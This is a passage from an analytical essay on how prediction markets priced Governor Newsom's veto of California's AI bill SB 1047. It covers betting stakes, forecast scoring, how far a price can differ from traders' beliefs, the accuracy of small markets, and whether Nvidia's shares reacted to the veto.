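A stake of 75% is reckless unless the 95% estimate is right, since a trader who lost would have only a quarter of their wealth left. If the true chance of a veto was 85%, the Kelly stake was only 25%, and someone who kept staking 75% on bets like this would get poorer over time. To break even in the long run, they needed a true chance of about 89%. The best stake also depends on the risk that the site would fail or resolve the question wrongly. If there was a 3% chance of not getting paid for a correct bet, the chance of being paid fell from 95% to about 92%, and the best stake fell to about 61%.

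The table's figures also hold only if the trader can buy any amount at one price. On Manifold, each purchase raises the price of the next share. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) analyzes this effect using the pool formula described earlier. Suppose a pool holds 2,000 Yes shares and 500 No shares, which puts the bill's chance at 20%. A trader who keeps buying No until its price reaches 95%, their own estimate, spends about 2,359 mana and gets about 2,630 shares. If they are right, they gain about 11% instead of the 25% they would gain at a fixed price. Allowing for the 5% chance that they are wrong, their expected gain is about 6%.

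### Why the money might have stayed on the table

US law kept many of the people best placed to predict Newsom's decision out of these markets. Polymarket was an offshore site that did not officially accept US customers. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, was still fighting in court to list contracts on elections. A judge had ruled in Kalshi's favor in September, but an appeal by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission was holding the contracts up, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024). Kalshi listed its first election contracts on 4 October, five days after the veto (Crane and Strumpf, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, 2026). The dispute was about elections, not bills, but it shows how little room US exchanges had for political contracts of any kind.

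Limits on bet size also reduced potential profits. PredictIt, a smaller US market, let each trader put no more than $850 into a contract. Under the same cap, a trader buying No shares on SB 1047 at 80 cents could have made at most about $210. Manifold accepted Americans, but its main SB 1047 market paid only in mana. The version with cash prizes drew only about $6,000 in trading, at the one-for-one rate that Rasooly and Rozzi give for Manifold's redeemable currency.

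Traders also had the much larger presidential election market to think about. By 16 September they had bet $910 million on it at Polymarket, according to Astral Codex Ten. That was more than 1,600 times the final volume of the SB 1047 contract. A professional who spent a day studying Newsom's relations with the technology industry might have earned only a few hundred dollars for the work.

Betting could have damaged the reputations of people with inside knowledge. British politicians had just faced a scandal over bets on the date of their general election, and one of the most notorious bets was for only £100. A member of Newsom's staff who bet on the bill would have risked their career for a similar sum.

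These obstacles are a fairly good answer to Zvi's question. A knowledgeable person could easily have left a 15-cent error alone. But the obstacles also affected anyone who thought the market was underestimating the bill's chances, so they don't show whether the price was wrong, or in which direction. The market also responded to Newsom's remarks by falling 26 points in one day, which is hard to reconcile with a simple shortage of trading.

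Some people did bet on a veto, including the two No holders who gave their estimates in *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*. Ball's complaint applies better to the other traders, who didn't follow them.

### Scoring the forecasts

Since SB 1047 didn't become law, each forecast's Brier score is the square of the probability it gave to the bill becoming law. Lower scores are better. The table gives scores for the forecasts that can be dated at least roughly, including Manifold's prices on 20 September.

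| Forecast | Date (2024) | Chance of becoming law | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom's usual veto rate alone | Early September | 85% | 0.72 |
| Manifold price | Early September | About 50% | 0.25 |
| Manifold trader who put a veto at 60% | Early September | 40% | 0.16 |
| Manifold trader who put a veto at 80% | Early September | 20% | 0.04 |
| Polymarket, before Newsom's remarks | 17 September | 46% | 0.21 |
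| Polymarket, after his remarks | 17 September | 20% | 0.04 |
| Zvi's Manifold market | 20 September | 26% | 0.07 |
| Manifold's sign, veto or neither market | 20 September | 23% | 0.05 |

Forecasts can be compared fairly only with others from the same date, because later ones drew on more evidence. Polymarket's 46% before Newsom's remarks and its 20% afterward could both have been sensible. Among the early forecasters, the trader who reasoned from Newsom's incentives did best, with a score equal to Polymarket's after the remarks.

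Ball gave no probability. A forecast of a 95% chance of a veto would have scored 0.0025, only about 0.04 better than Polymarket after the remarks. If Newsom had signed, the same forecast would have scored 0.90, worse than Polymarket's 0.64.

None of these scores shows that a forecaster was well calibrated, because calibration is measured over many forecasts. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. The outcome of SB 1047 was a single event, and a veto is compatible with any forecast short of certainty that the bill would become law.

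The veto is weak evidence for the trader's 80% estimate over the market's 50%, since it was 1.6 times as probable under the trader's estimate. Someone who had thought the two equally credible beforehand would now favor the trader by about 62% to 38%. The veto is stronger evidence against the 85% forecast, which implied a 15% chance of a veto, less than a fifth of the trader's estimate.

More bills would help show which forecast was better. Suppose that, for each of 20 similar but independent bills, the trader again put the chance of becoming law at 20% and the market price again implied 50%. On average, four would become law if the trader were right and ten if the market were right. If we sided with the trader whenever six or fewer became law, and with the market otherwise, we would choose wrongly less than one time in ten, provided that one of the two forecasts was correct. A governor rarely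 gets 20 bills like SB 1047, though, and his decisions on them wouldn't be independent.

### How far can a price lie from what traders believe?

Ball was criticizing the traders, but the price is the only record of what most of them believed. How much we can infer from it about their average belief depends on how they bet. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, analyzed an extreme case in which each trader has a fixed budget and bets all of it on whichever side looks underpriced, even if only by a cent.

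Each Yes share needs a matching No share. At a price of 46 cents, $46 buys 100 Yes shares and $54 buys 100 No shares. The market balances when 46% of the money belongs to people who think the bill's chance is above 46%, and the other 54% belongs to people who think it is below. It doesn't matter how far above or below 46% their estimates are, because everyone bets their whole budget.

The average belief is lowest if the optimists think the bill's chance is barely above 46% and the pessimists think it is zero. That gives 0.46 × 0.46, or about 21%. The average is highest if the optimists are certain the bill will become law and the pessimists think its chance is just under 46%. That gives 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.46, or about 71%. For any price B, the limits are B² and 2B − B². At Polymarket's later price of 20%, they are 4% and 36%.

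The two ranges overlap between 21% and 36%, so under Manski's assumptions the price could have fallen from 46% to 20% without any change in the average belief. That would be odd, though, because some traders would have had to grow more confident that the bill would become law after hearing Newsom criticize it.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's case a worst-case scenario. If traders follow the Kelly rule, the price equals their average belief, weighted by wealth. Wolfers and Zitzewitz find that with other ordinary degrees of caution, prices between 20 and 80 cents are generally very close to the average belief. Their main real example is George W. Bush's re-election in 2004. On the eve of the vote, his contract cost 55 cents and 62% of people in polls expected him to win. From those two figures, they calculated an average belief between 54% and 59% under every set of assumptions they tried.

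They allow an exception for opinions that are very spread out, especially when traders fall into two camps. SB 1047 may have been such a case, with some people relying on Newsom's veto rate and others on his incentives. In the earlier example, where traders with 40% of the money gave the bill an 85% chance and the rest gave it 20%, the Kelly rule gives a price of 46% and Manski's model gives 40%.

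Newsom's remarks then lowered the two camps' estimates to about 62% and 7%. In Manski's model the price would stay at 40%, because the first camp would still consider Yes underpriced and the second would still consider it overpriced. But Polymarket's price fell by 26 points. Either traders with a lot of money switched sides that day or, more plausibly, traders adjusted the size of their bets, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume. It seems safe to read the fall as a real change in what traders thought.

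A price can also be a good forecast without matching anyone's average belief. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) made this point against an early version of Manski's paper, calling the paper something of a red herring. Supporters of prediction markets say that prices predict events well, and Manski had not offered a better way to combine what people know. Whether small markets like those on SB 1047 predict well has to be judged from their record.

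### How accurate are small markets?

Crane and Strumpf provide some support for Ball's suspicion about thin trading. In the 2024 presidential race, the four large markets they studied had Brier scores (lower is better) between 0.166 and 0.185, while the best of three poll-based models scored 0.241. But Kalshi's contracts on 24 House races attracted less than $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. On those races, the market scored 0.241 and a poll-based model from FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192. Anyone who trusted the model could have made money betting against the market. The House contracts opened only six days before the election, which may explain part of the difference.

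SB 1047's contract drew about $554,000 of trading, much more than a typical House contract but far less than the presidential one. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) could score 679 of Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets. Those 679 averaged about $12 million of trading each, far more than SB 1047's contract. A week before the result, 76% of them had prices within 25 points of the outcome. The paper cautions that this record applies only to deep markets.

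Some of the large misses in that study were on sudden government decisions. A week before the deadline, one contract implied a 17% chance that the United States would strike Iran, and the strike happened. Anyone who had bought No at 83 cents as a safe bet would have lost the full amount. No on SB 1047 traded near that price after Newsom's remarks, and the Iran contract also depended on a choice by a national leader and a few advisers.

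Play-money markets have a better record than Ball's remark suggests. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared thousands of Manifold markets with their results. In markets about events outside the creator's own life, final prices differed from the actual frequency of Yes by only 0.9 percentage points on average, although the median market had just 12 traders besides its creator. Markets about the creator's own goals were 4.4 points too optimistic. However, the comparison uses each market's last price, by which time the answer is often nearly known, so it is weaker evidence of Manifold's accuracy two or three weeks ahead.

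It is less clear whether real money would have helped. Chen and colleagues cite research in which play-money markets forecast sports about as well as real-money ones, and research in which real money improved forecasts of other events. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a football forecasting contest with almost 2,000 entrants. Two mock entries that copied market prices, one from a real-money site and one from a play-money site, finished seventh and ninth.

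Small markets can be slow to correct mistakes. In an experiment covering 817 Manifold markets, Rasooly and Rozzi placed random bets that raised some prices by five points and lowered others by five, and they left a third group of markets alone. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A five-point error in an SB 1047 market could therefore have lasted from Newsom's remarks until the veto. But prices were harder to move in markets with more traders and in those with a counterpart on another site, and SB 1047 had both advantages over the typical Manifold market.

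The strongest evidence on Ball's side concerns political markets in general. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that political prices tend to sit too close to 50%. Unlikely events happen even less often than their prices imply, and likely ones more often. Le measures this with a slope, the number by which the logarithm of the odds is multiplied to correct a price. A slope of 1 means prices need no correction, and the average for political markets on Polymarket is 1.45.

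Applying that slope to SB 1047 lowers a 20% chance of the bill becoming law to about 12%. The chance of a veto rises from 80% to about 88%, which makes No a good purchase at 80 cents, with an expected return of about 10% and a Kelly stake of about 40% of the trader's bankroll. The same correction lowers a 46% chance of the bill becoming law only to 44%. The correction therefore supports Ball's view of the market after the remarks, but not his claim that the markets were poor throughout.

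The correction is rough because it ignores any general tendency for political contracts to end as No, and because much of the data comes from elections. Slopes also vary widely between kinds of political market. Contracts about the Trump administration may resemble a governor's decision more than election contracts do, and their slopes on Kalshi ranged from 0.54 to 1.64 depending on how long the contract had left. A slope of 0.54 means that prices were too extreme rather than too cautious.

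After 17 September, traders should probably have put the chance of a veto above 80%, perhaps at 85% or 90%. At those odds No was a bargain, but buyers could still have lost money, and Ball's "obvious" overstates the evidence. His case for the earlier weeks depends on how well someone could predict what Newsom in particular would do, since the general record of small markets doesn't show that a price near 50% was foolish.

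### Did the stock market notice?

Zvi raised the free-money question while defending his stock-market test, the idea that AI companies' shares should have risen as the bill's chances fell. The shares didn't move noticeably on 17 September, or when trading opened on Monday, 30 September, the day after the veto. He said the combined reaction, and Nvidia's in particular, was incompatible with the bill having a substantial effect on the industry as a whole.

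He relied on Nvidia because the bill could have helped or hurt other companies. Google and Microsoft might have gained from a law that burdened a few large developers, if it also held back their rivals. Meta's investors might have welcomed a law that discouraged the company from giving its models away. But a slowdown in AI development would have cut demand for Nvidia's chips.

One objection is that investors already expected the veto, in which case they would have learned nothing from it. Researchers who study court rulings face the same problem. *Law on the Market?* (2015), which looks for unusual share-price movements around US Supreme Court decisions, explains that an expected ruling is already reflected in share prices. A price movement after the ruling may reflect the change in the law, a change in what people expected, or both.

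Zvi pointed to 17 September because the bill's chance of becoming law fell by 26 points on Polymarket that day, so the veto couldn't have been fully priced in before. But that follows only if Nvidia's investors agreed with Polymarket's few hundred traders. If investors had given the bill a 5% chance all along, even a law that would have cut Nvidia's value by 20% would have lowered its share price by only 1%, and the veto could have restored no more than that.

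Even if investors agreed with Polymarket, the test could still detect only a large effect with the second day added. The bill's chance of becoming law fell from 46% to zero over the two days, so Nvidia should have regained 46% of whatever the law would have cost it. If its shares normally moved by about 2.5% a day, they would typically move by about 3.5% over two days. A gain would need to be about twice that, or 7%, to stand out. For Nvidia to gain that much, the expected loss from the law would have had to be roughly 15% of its value.

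On the second day, as Zvi acknowledged, investors were also worried about damage at Spruce Pine, a North Carolina town that supplies quartz for making semiconductors. Bad news about chip supplies could have hidden a gain from the veto. A fuller study would compare Nvidia with companies that faced the same quartz problem but had little at stake in SB 1047, such as makers of chips for cars.
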